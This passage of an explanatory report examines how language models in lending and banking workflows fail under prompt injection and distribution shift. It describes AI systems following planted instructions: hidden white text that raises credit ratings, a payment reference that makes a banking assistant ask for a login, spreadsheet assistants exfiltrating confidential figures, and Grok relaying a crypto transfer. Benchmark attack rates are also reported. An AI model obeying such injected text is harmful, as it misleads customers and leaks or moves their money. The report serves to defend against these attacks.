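# Robustness of large language models in regulated financial decisions: prompt injection, distribution shift and fallback design

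## What does a language model do inside a regulated financial decision?

Banks, insurers and brokers make many decisions that the law requires them to justify, record or make fairly, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a claim or report a suspicious transfer. The steps leading to such a decision form a regulated decision workflow. Firms have automated parts of these workflows with conventional software for decades. In the past few years they have added large language models, mostly to handle material that software handles badly, such as scanned payslips, medical reports, emails and free-text notes on a file. These models can fail in new ways, because someone can plant text in a document to steer the model, or the documents and customers can change until the model no longer handles them well.

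### Models, contexts and agents

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then trains it further to follow instructions. The model's context is everything it receives for one answer. This includes the system prompt, which holds the operating firm's standing instructions, and the material the model has to work on, such as a customer's bank statement. The model receives both as one stretch of text.

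A tool is a function that the surrounding software lets the model call, for example to look up a balance or send an email. The model writes a request and ordinary code carries it out. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. It chooses a step, receives the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. A model without tools can only produce text, so it can cause harm only through a person or program that relies on that text.

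Few financial firms build the model themselves. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 63% of the firms surveyed run internal workflows on a foundation (general-purpose) model from an outside company.

### A lender with 1,000 applications a day

A hypothetical US consumer lender receives 1,000 loan applications a day. Its workflow has five stages after the applicant uploads the documents.

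| Stage | Who or what does it | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Language model | Payslips, bank statements | Income and debts as structured fields |
| Case summary | Language model | The same documents and the fields | A short account of the applicant's finances |
| Decision | Decision engine | The fields | Approve, decline or refer, with reasons |
| Review | Staff, about 80 cases a day | Referred files with their summaries | Approve or decline |
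| Letter | Language model | The outcome and the reasons | A draft letter to the applicant |

The decision engine is conventional software that applies fixed rules or a statistical score to structured fields and does not read payslips. Suppose it approves applications when monthly debt payments are below 36% of monthly income, refers them between 36% and 45%, and declines them above 45%.

Suppose an applicant earns $2,215 every two weeks and pays $1,250 a month on existing debts. With 26 pay periods a year, monthly income is 2,215 × 26 / 12, or about $4,800. Debt payments are 26% of that, and the engine approves the application. If the model records $2,215 as monthly income, the ratio becomes 56% and the engine declines. The engine has applied its rule correctly, but to the wrong income. The letter then gives the engine's actual reason, high debt relative to income, even though this is false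 of the applicant.

Staff could handle 200 cases a day, but the engine normally refers only about 80. For the other 920, nobody checks the extracted figures against the documents before the decision. The misread payslip is in one of those cases, so the lender will probably learn of the error only if the applicant complains.

### Four roles, in rising order of consequence

The least consequential role is extracting facts, though the stakes are still not small. Banks use document-reading tools on loan files, much as the lender does. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, asked 230 US banking professionals which kind of decision-support AI carried the greatest operational or compliance risk. In its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 28% chose document-reading tools, 21% chose generative AI assistants, and 37% rated all the kinds equally. These figures reflect opinions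 about risk rather than counts of failures. But Wolters Kluwer's explanation, that an extraction error in a loan file has direct legal consequences, fits the lender example.

Summarising a case gives the model more latitude, because it must select what to include. In anti-money-laundering work, software vendors offer models that turn an alert and a customer's transaction history into a draft narrative for an investigator. Omissions in the draft are harder to catch than wrong numbers, which the investigator can check against the file. The draft gives no sign that something is missing, and an investigator who trusts it has little reason to open the original records.

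A model that recommends a decision proposes the outcome itself. Sanctions screening is a natural place for this, because when software flags a customer whose name resembles one on a sanctions list, somebody has to judge whether they are the same person. US bank examiners now ask about AI in sanctions screening, customer verification and lending, according to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026). In credit, researchers have also tried giving a language model part of this role. In some of the 60 studies that Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025) reviewed in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*, a language model turns free text into a risk indicator, and a conventional statistical model then combines it with other data to produce the score.

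A model acts when it uses a tool to change something outside the conversation, such as by sending a message, freezing an account or making a payment. The most common customer-facing use is a fairly low-risk one, automated customer communications. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 16% of respondents used agents for this in a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (the UK's conduct regulator). Payments are among the riskiest actions because the firm may not get the money back.

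Technical sophistication does not determine this order. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC, which supervises US national banks, makes the point in a 2026 framework for its examiners: a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. (The document calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of October 2026, but it means what everyone else calls AI.)

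The lender's model never recommends anything and holds no payment tool, yet for 920 applications a day the income it extracts goes straight into an automatic decision. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as amplification, where model outputs trigger further automated steps such as credit approval or transaction blocking, so a small deviation early in the chain can grow into a large effect. An extraction step that nobody checks can therefore matter as much as a recommendation. Similarly, drafting a letter becomes an action once software sends it without a member of staff reading it.

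### How widely financial firms use these systems

Almost every recent survey finds that most financial firms use AI in some form. In the UK survey, 86% of 196 responding firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution that the respondents and the scope changed between surveys. Language models account for much of the growth. Foundation models made up 17% of AI uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Two years later, generative AI, a similar but not identical category, made up 56% of reported systems.

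The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 71% of financial firms were adopting generative AI and 52% were adopting agents, though more than half of those adopting agents were still running pilots. A Bank of Japan survey, reported in Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* (2026), found that over 90% of the country's financial institutions use generative AI and that most of them say it needs improvement in all areas.

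US figures are lower and have risen fast. Among mid-sized institutions, 49% of banks had deployed generative AI by early 2026, up from 16% a year before, and 59% of credit unions had, up from 36% (CU Times, *CU Leaders Remain Optimistic Despite Unmet Economic Expectations*, 2026). Even these figures may be too high for the sector as a whole. The underlying study, Cornerstone Advisors' *What's Going On in Banking 2026* (2026), describes its respondents as unusually forward-thinking about technology. Small banks also face more obstacles than large ones, including older computer systems and difficulty hiring (Avaradi, Halbersleben, Liu and colleagues, *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending*, 2026).

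How much firms let the systems do is a separate matter, and here the UK survey is the most informative. Of the 105 firms that completed it in full, 80% had deployed agents. The types of use overlap, since one firm can report several:

| Use of agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting human decisions | 80% |
| Acting within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
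| Broad autonomy, with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting deployments planned for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Other parts of the business may give AI more autonomy. Tolomia reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents during 2026 that work for hours without human intervention.

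Some published interpretations of such surveys claim more than the answers support. Wolters Kluwer asked respondents where agents posed the greatest risk without enough human control. About 13% replied that they had no deployment yet, and Wolters Kluwer inferred that the vast majority of institutions were already deploying or planning agents in high-stakes customer-facing work. This inference is weak because a banker can name a risk without running the system. These surveys also rely on self-reports and count firms rather than decisions, so a bank with one small pilot counts as much as a bank that passes every loan file through a model.

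### What "regulated" adds

A lender has obligations beyond those of an online shop, which can apologise and refund the customer when its model misreads an order. Four of these obligations determine how the lender's system may fail.

A lender must tell a declined applicant the main reasons for the decision, and these must be the real reasons, so a fluent letter based on a misread payslip does not meet the obligation. The lender must also keep records good enough for someone to reconstruct the decision later. These would sensibly include the uploaded documents, the extracted fields, the version of the model and its system prompt, and the outcome.

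Engineers who distrust a system usually want to switch it off. But applications keep arriving and their deadlines still apply, so a lender that stops making decisions has also failed.

Finally, the lender must treat similar applicants alike. Two applicants with the same income and debts should get the same answer, whichever company issued their payslips. If the applicants whose documents the model misreads are disproportionately from a group protected by discrimination law, the errors may amount to unlawful discrimination. The exact duties depend on the country and the product.

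### Why average accuracy is not robustness

Accuracy is the share of cases in some collection that a system gets right. A highly accurate system can still have very little robustness, which is the degree to which it keeps working when cases are unusual, conditions change, or somebody has designed a case to make it fail.

Suppose the lender's model extracts income correctly for 98% of ordinary applications and incorrectly for every application of one particular kind. Let that kind be payslips from a payroll company that prints the pay period on a second page, so that the model always takes two weeks' pay for a month's. If these make up a share *p* of all applications, overall accuracy is

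0.98 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*.

With *p* at 1%, accuracy is 97.0%. Total failure on one kind of payslip has lowered it by only one percentage point, which a manager watching the average would hardly notice.

The problem would be more visible to the applicants. On a normal day the model makes about 20 errors among the 990 ordinary applications. If some of these errors are too high and others too low, many will leave the outcome unchanged. The other 10 errors all understate the applicant's income by more than half. Over 250 working days they affect 2,500 people, and the engine will wrongly decline many of them.

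Spot checks do not reliably find the problem either. If 1% of applications are of the failing kind, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none. If one does appear, the sample will also contain roughly two ordinary errors that look much like it. The remedy is to measure accuracy separately for each kind of document and applicant, and to look at the worst result as well as the average. This only works for kinds that somebody has thought to separate, and nobody can list in advance every way a payslip might be odd.

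*p* also changes over time. If several large employers move to that payroll company and *p* rises to 10%, accuracy drops to about 88% even though the model has not changed. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a firm used to build or test a system and the cases the system now processes.

An attacker can do worse than that by choosing which cases to send. Someone who discovers a kind of document that always fools the model can submit only that kind, and the 98% is irrelevant for those applications. One such method is prompt injection, which uses text to make a language model follow an attacker's instruction instead of the operator's. The obvious place to hide that text in the lender's workflow is an uploaded document.

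When the lender can no longer trust the extracted figures, it needs a fallback, which is an arrangement that takes over all or part of a task when the model is unavailable or not trusted. Staff cannot take over the whole task for long, because they can review only 200 of the 1,000 applications that arrive each day. After five working days, 4,000 applicants would be waiting.

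## How can text in a document or a payment steer the model?

The applicant supplies almost all the text that the lender's model reads, and the model receives it in the same stretch of text as the lender's system prompt. If a payslip contains an instruction to report a higher income, the model may follow that instruction as if the lender had written it.

### One stream of text

Developers label each stretch of the input as the system prompt, the user's message or the output of a tool, and they train models to obey the system prompt first and to treat tool output only as information. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and they affect the model's behavior only because of its training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security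 boundary".

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the labels affect a model's internal processing. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different labels and trained a small classifier (a probe) to recover the label from the numbers the model computes as it reads. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the probe's scale for reasoning. The same passages scored 83% with no labels and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as a user's text, so the model was identifying the text by its style.

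This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe showed the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where it showed the most. This is only a correlation, but in another experiment Ye and colleagues reworded the injected text while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A model may therefore treat a sentence on a payslip as an operator's instruction if it reads like one, whatever label surrounds it.

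Better training might strengthen the labels. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot make them perfect. They start from the embedding, the step that turns each token into a list of numbers. The word "income" gets the same numbers whether the lender or the applicant wrote it. Any test that tries to recover the source of a text from the model's representations of it has a minimum error rate of

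½ × (1 − TV).

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. The formula assumes that both kinds of text are equally common. At a TV of 0.9, even the best test gets 5% of cases wrong. The untrusted text also feeds into the computation that determines whether the model refuses a request or calls a tool. Because people can write the same content in endless ways, no finite amount of training can confirm that the model handles all of them correctly.

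The result rests partly on an assumption. The overlap is obvious for single tokens, but deeper representations also take in the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that these overlap too. The lack of a guarantee also does not show how often attacks succeed in practice. The list of designs that the proof does not cover is more useful to a lender. These designs process trusted and untrusted text separately, block untrusted text from reaching certain computations, or leave authorisation to software outside the model. The lender's decision engine is outside the model, so a sentence on a payslip cannot directly trigger an approval, but it could still alter the income figure that the engine takes from the model.

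### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have faced a similar problem, called SQL injection, since the 1990s. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname. The visitor can then type a surname followed by characters that end the name and begin a new command, which the database runs. Attackers have used this to copy or alter whole databases.

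Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for a customer's surname, and supplies the surname separately. The database treats the surname as a value, even if it looks like a command. If someone enters a command to delete all records as the surname, the database looks for a customer with that name, finds none, and deletes nothing.

A prompt has no equivalent of the placeholder that keeps data separate from instructions in a parameterised SQL query. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish instructions from data. Developers can train models to prioritise instructions, mark out the data, or try to detect attacks. These measures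 can lower the risk, but they impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

The article instead proposes a comparison with the confused deputy, the security term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises firms to limit the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider another technology if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

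Some advice to lenders overlooks this difference. FinBox Research's *Infinite Loop#31*, a newsletter from a lending-software vendor, recommends that lenders treat uploaded documents with the same discipline as parameterised queries. Its practical suggestions, such as checking extracted details against a direct bank feed, are mostly sound. But it also suggests passing only structured fields to the model, when in the lender's workflow the model has to read the document to produce those fields.

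### Direct injection, indirect injection and forgery

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. FINOS, a foundation where financial firms develop shared software and standards, gives the example of a customer who manipulates an advice chatbot into disclosing the firm's investment algorithms or skipping its suitability checks. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in something the model will read later. An applicant who hides an instruction in a payslip is using the indirect form, since applicants can reach the lender's model only through documents.

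Research has moved towards the indirect form as agents have spread. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 papers on attacks, 20 of them on indirect injection. In 27 of the 37, the attack text was hard for a person to notice, for example because it blended into a long document or used an unusual encoding. The review treats supply-chain injection as a separate category, in which the attacker plants text in a model's training data or in a reference library the model searches.

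Document forgery differs from prompt injection because a forged payslip states a false income but gives the model no instructions. It would deceive a human reader too, and a model that extracts the false figure has read the document correctly. Lenders have long experience of forgery, and they check whether a document is authentic and whether the employer or bank confirms its contents.

Checking that a document is authentic does not catch prompt injection, because a genuine document can contain an instruction to the model. Bank statements are especially exposed because the bank prints the reference that the sender wrote for each incoming payment. Someone who sends the applicant one cent can therefore place a sentence of their choosing in an authentic statement, with or without the applicant's knowledge. Confirming the applicant's income with the employer would still expose a wrong figure,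 whatever its cause.

Some documents fall between ordinary forgery and prompt injection. A PDF can state a false salary in white text on a white background without including any instructions. A person looking at the page sees the true salary, while the model may receive both. A lender that searches documents only for suspicious instructions would miss this forgery.

### Where strangers can write

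A financial firm's files contain a lot of text written by outsiders. FINOS and Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, have each listed fields that can carry a prompt injection. The table combines their lists and adds imported spreadsheets and social media posts.

| Field | Who can write to it | Where a model may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip or other uploaded file | The applicant, or whoever prepared the file | Extraction, case summaries |
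| Payment reference | Anyone who sends the customer money | Bank statements, banking assistants |
| Merchant name and details | The business taking the payment | Spending summaries, fraud alerts |
| Email, support message, feedback form | Customers and anyone else with the address | Complaint handling, customer service |
| Staff notes on a customer | Staff, who may paste in a customer's words | Case histories |
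| Imported spreadsheet | Whoever compiled it | Financial analysis |
| News, market report, web page, social media post | Publishers, or anyone with an account | Research summaries, trading agents |

Most of these fields were harmless when only people and conventional software read them. A clerk who found an instruction in a payment reference to raise a customer's income would ignore or report it, and conventional software would store it as text.

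Staff notes are easy to overlook as a source of injected text because they look internal. If an employee copies a paragraph from a customer's email into a note, a model reading the note cannot reliably tell that an outsider wrote it. The same problem arises when one model's output becomes another program's input.

### An altered fact or score

Injected text can do harm in finance mainly by changing a fact or a score, showing a customer a misleading message, or causing an action that nobody authorised. Most of the documented cases are demonstrations by security companies, which have a commercial interest in showing the danger. The one theft among the documented cases took place at a crypto service, not a supervised lender.

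Snyk's *Prompt Injection Exploits Invisible PDF Text to Pass Credit Score Analysis* demonstrates that hidden text in a document can change a model's credit rating. Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, built an app for a fictional bank. The app extracted the text of an uploaded financial statement and asked a model to rate the customer's credit as excellent, fair or poor. The model gave a rating of poor for the original statement, but excellent for a copy that looked identical on screen and had white text added to the white page.

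The software passed the model text that no person could see on the page, and that text influenced the model's rating even though the developers had put the bank's rules and the customer's document under separate role labels. The test is weak evidence about current systems because it used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and Snyk does not say how many attempts it made. The hidden text also combined an instruction to give a high rating with false claims about the customer's savings and payment history, so the test does not show how much of the change in rating came from the instruction and how much from the false claims.

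An attacker would have to change a number, because the lender's model does not rate applicants. If an applicant earns $4,800 a month and pays $2,400 on debts, the ratio is 50% and the engine should decline. If an injected sentence leads the model to record an income of $7,000, the ratio falls to 34% and the engine approves. The application is then one of the 920 a day whose figures nobody checks. An applicant with a ratio of 40% also benefits, because a small increase in the recorded income moves the case from referral to approval, so staff do not review it.

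### A misleading message

In the lender's case the customer attacks the firm, but Blue41 tested an attack in which a stranger targets the customer through the bank. A "leading European bank", which Blue41 does not name, had an assistant in its app that answered questions about a customer's account. The testers sent a transfer of two cents (one cent elsewhere in Blue41's write-up) with a prompt injection in the payment reference. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the reference along with them and produced a request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank.

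Such a message is more convincing than an ordinary phishing email because it appears inside the bank's own app and the assistant can mention the customer's real transactions. The bank's injection filters caught a crude version of the text but missed a more careful one that looked like ordinary transaction data when read by itself.

A stranger's text could pass as a message from the bank because the assistant did not treat the reference as untrusted and the app did not effectively limit the assistant's ability to ask for a login. This was a controlled test with no reported loss, and Blue41 says the bank's fixes worked. Blue41 sells the kind of monitoring it recommends. Its account shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked, because it doesn't give the number of attempts.

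### An unauthorised action

Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and expense software, offers an assistant that edits spreadsheets. *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, reports a flaw in it. PromptArmor opened a workbook containing a confidential financial model and imported a table of industry growth figures with an instruction hidden in white text. A user then asked the assistant to compare the company with its industry. The assistant followed the hidden instruction and inserted a formula that loaded an image from an outside web address with the confidential figures attached. When the spreadsheet tried to load the image, it sent the figures to PromptArmor's server.

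There was no approval step between the assistant's output and an action with outside effects, so the assistant could insert such a formula without asking anyone. This was again a demonstration, and PromptArmor reports no theft of customer data. PromptArmor notified Ramp on 19 February 2026 and, after two reminders, heard on 16 March that Ramp had fixed the problem.

Asking the user for approval is not always enough. PromptArmor found nearly the same weakness in Anthropic's Claude for Excel, which asked for approval without showing the dangerous formula. Anthropic has since added a red warning that shows the full formula. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* (2026) reports that an injection in one sheet could expose other workbooks in the same account, even when the user had set the assistant to require approval for edits.

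The real theft took place on 4 May 2026 and involved two systems. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to public posts on the social network X. Bankr runs a bot that transfers cryptocurrency when X users ask it to in a post. The bot automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and it had created one for Grok's account.

The Bankr bot reported the transfer that day. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the events that led to it. The attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership token that widened its transfer permissions, then posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok publicly replied with a plain English translation, which was a transfer request addressed to the Bankr bot. The bot carried out the request and sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens. The Morse post disappeared before CryptoSlate could examine it, so its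 exact wording is uncertain.

Reports of the value differ. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* (2026) about $174,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* about $200,000. The widely repeated figure of $204,000 appears in FinBox Research, which, unlike the other accounts, describes the attack as a command hidden in a coding prompt. Bankr's founder said 80% of the money came back. According to BeInCrypto, a group of DRB holders replied that the attacker offered to return it only after the community had obtained his personal details.

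Grok did little more than translate a message. The decisive failure was in Bankr's bot, which accepted a chatbot's public reply as an order from the wallet's owner. An earlier version of the bot had ignored all replies from Grok for this reason, but the developers lost that rule when they rewrote the software. Bankr said that a prompt injection "got grok to issue a transfer instruction", which is accurate but leaves out the bot's failure.

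In a much larger crypto theft in October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, partly by misusing an internal AI tool. On the published evidence, they did this through stolen access, as they might have misused any other internal system, so the theft does not belong with the cases above. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, relays Binance's account that the attackers got malware onto an engineer's computer through a fake job interview, used that computer to reach the AI tool, and used the tool to compromise two colleagues' machines. The account, as relayed, mentions no injected text. Neither does the security executive Ori Segal, who argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that every step except the use of the AI tool was conventional.

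## How often do injection attacks succeed, and do filters stop them?

The demonstrations by Snyk and Blue41 do not show how often such attacks succeed. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Reports of this rate should include the number of attempts, because an attacker who fails once can usually try again. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, depending mostly on the model, the attacker's goal and how much effort and knowledge the test allows the attacker.

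### Attacks on simulated financial agents

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for financial agents. It has 31 simulated workflows based on real regulatory cases, such as approving a personal loan or reviewing a cross-border payment. Each workflow has a working database and tools that change it, so the test can check what the agent did, for example whether it approved a loan above the limit, instead of relying on what it wrote.

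The workflows contain 107 weaknesses, most of which could allow rule violations (35%) or fraudulent approvals (28%). Yang and colleagues prepared eight attacks on each weakness, 856 in all, and added 107 honest requests to measure false alarms. The table gives their results for ten models. The middle column averages the results for their two prompt injection techniques.

| Model | All 856 attacks | The 214 prompt injections | Weaknesses that at least one attack exploited |
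|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 51.4% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 41.1% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 40.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.6% | 34.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 26.6% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 23.8% | 55.1% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 22.9% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 18.7% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 7.5% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 5.6% | 26.2% |

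The last column is the most worrying for a firm, because a fraudster needs only one method that works. It also changes the ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted slightly more attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but attackers exploited more of Haiku's weaknesses at least once.

Only a quarter of the attacks were prompt injections. Half were jailbreaks, which try to persuade a model to break its own rules, for instance by giving it a role to play. The other quarter used social pressure, such as posing as an executive or claiming an emergency. All of them reached the agent as a user's request, whereas the attack at the lender came through a document. The 50.0% is the rate for models without added defences, although the paper's abstract presents it as a failure of existing defence mechanisms.

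The paper's text does not always match its tables. The text gives a 64.5% success rate for gradual persuasion over several turns on Qwen3-Max, but the table lists 38.3%.

The comparison between sectors has a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues conclude that insurance is easier to attack than credit, and the results for nine of the ten models fit this. On Qwen3-Max, attacks succeeded 65.2% of the time in insurance and 41.3% in credit. They argue that credit decisions follow explicit numerical limits, while insurance leaves room for exceptions and urgent claims. One logged case supports the part about credit. An attacker posing as a colleague asked the agent to approve a 1.5 million yuan loan for a customer earning 15,000 a month, and the agent refused because the amount exceeded the limit.

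But the sector labels look wrong. The paper's full list of scenarios puts automated insurance claims under credit, and its four "insurance" scenarios are supply-chain credit, the valuation of wealth products, online debt collection and trust products. The published percentages fit this list. The 41.3% for credit is 76 successes out of the 184 credit attacks listed, whereas the 25 credit weaknesses reported elsewhere in the paper would make 200 attacks. So the comparison is probably not between insurance and credit, and it gives lenders no reassurance.

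### Instructions hidden in data

The largest body of evidence on indirect injection comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with partners including the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers of the models under attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a computer screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

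Participants planted text in something the agent would read, such as an email or a file. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep the agent's reply from revealing that action. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages real attackers rarely have, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

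For the lender, though, the concealment rule makes these rates too low. Nobody reads the model's replies during extraction, so an attacker has nobody to deceive. If an attack counts as successful whenever the model takes the harmful action, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rises to about 16%, and the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are between 1% and 3%.

Attacks also carried over from one model to another. In the follow-up test, the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Someone could therefore refine a payslip containing an injection on a publicly available model, then submit it to the lender once. Attacks rarely carried over from weaker models to more resistant ones. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, so using a more resistant model protects the lender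 from people who practise on weaker ones.

In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested a fictitious banking assistant on 16 tasks from AgentDojo, a common test set for agents. They planted text telling the assistant to email the customer's personal data to an attacker. The attack succeeded about 20% of the time for most models, and about 15% of the time on average in a larger set of 48 tasks.

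The models tested are now old, but the pattern is still useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disclosed ordinary personal data in 93% of the trials that did not mention a password, and never when the attacker asked only for the password. Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training had taught the models to withhold passwords. It would not lead them to withhold an income figure. Tasks that involved extracting data or authorising something were the most vulnerable, and the lender's model mainly extracts data.

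The closest match to that job is a trial on industrial paperwork. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models turn material such as supplier quotes, inspection notes and shipping lists into structured records. Of 3,000 trials with an injected instruction, the attack succeeded in 1,953 (65.1%). That average depends heavily on the choice of models. Three small open models failed in 84% to 90% of trials and GPT-4o in 55.8%. A Claude Sonnet model, which the paper calls 4.6 in one place and 5 in another, failed in 10.7%.

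Instructions to replace a fact with a false one worked best, succeeding in every trial on GPT-4o and in 45% of trials on Claude, although Claude never followed an instruction to abandon its task. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to change a fact looks like an ordinary correction. This attack is the most serious for the lender because changing a monthly income from $4,800 to $7,000 does not require the model to do anything that looks dangerous.

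The trial probably overstates the risk somewhat. Half the attacks were in the prompt, and these succeeded more often (73.2%) than those in the document (57.0%). The scoring program also searched the output only for telltale text. In one case Claude reported that it had ignored an instruction to change a price to $0.01, and a search for the false price could count that warning as a successful attack. Some of the 45% may be such cases. Even so, the true figure would have to be many times lower to match the competition's result for Claude models.

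### Repeated attempts on newer models

In July 2026 Anthropic published the Claude Opus 5 system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It compares recent models on a successor to the competition, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in the comparison. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best non-Anthropic model, and 43.9% for Luna, the worst GPT-5.6 variant.

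Anthropic has an obvious interest in how this comparison turns out. But it tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. If anything, this difference favours the competitors.

The rates for a single attempt were much lower, at 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

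1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one successful injection in 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol would be 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%, nearly twice the measured 20.0%. They are not independent because some scenarios resist every attempt while others are easy to attack. An attacker who has failed several times is therefore probably facing a resistant scenario.

A simple example reproduces the figures. Suppose attacks never succeed in 78% of scenarios, and each attempt succeeds about 14% of the time in the other 22%. The overall success rate for one attempt is then 0.22 × 0.14, or about 3.1%. After 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack has succeeded in nearly 90% of the vulnerable scenarios, which is about 20% of all scenarios. Further attempts add little because few vulnerable scenarios are left.

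The gap between observed success rates and those expected from independent attempts widens with more attempts. An earlier Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, found success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten and over 99% after 100. A lender that applies the independence formula to an average rate will therefore overestimate the danger from one persistent attacker. It will also miss the possibility that a few kinds of document cause nearly all the successes, which would be more useful to know.

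The lender can limit how often one person applies, but many people can each try once. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 5 of the 1,000 daily applications contain an injection, the lender would face 1,250 attempts over a year of 250 working days. At a success rate of 0.2%, two or three would succeed, and at 3.1%, about 39. At 45%, the rate at which Claude accepted false facts in the compliance trial, more than 560 would succeed.

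These estimates differ by a factor of over 200, mainly because the tests measured different things. The competition and its successor asked agents to take clearly harmful actions, such as destroying data or sending money. The compliance trial asked models to write down a wrong value. No published test has measured the rate for current models reading payslips, so the lender cannot safely assume the low figure applies.

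The July figures may not apply to newer models, since one model can be much weaker than another from the same developer. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed in November.

### A guard model and 1,000 applications

A firm that cannot rely on the model to resist injection may add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs for attacks. Yang and colleagues tested three guard models on the FinVault cases. The last two columns of the table below show their results applied to the same lender's day, with 5 attacks among 1,000 applications.

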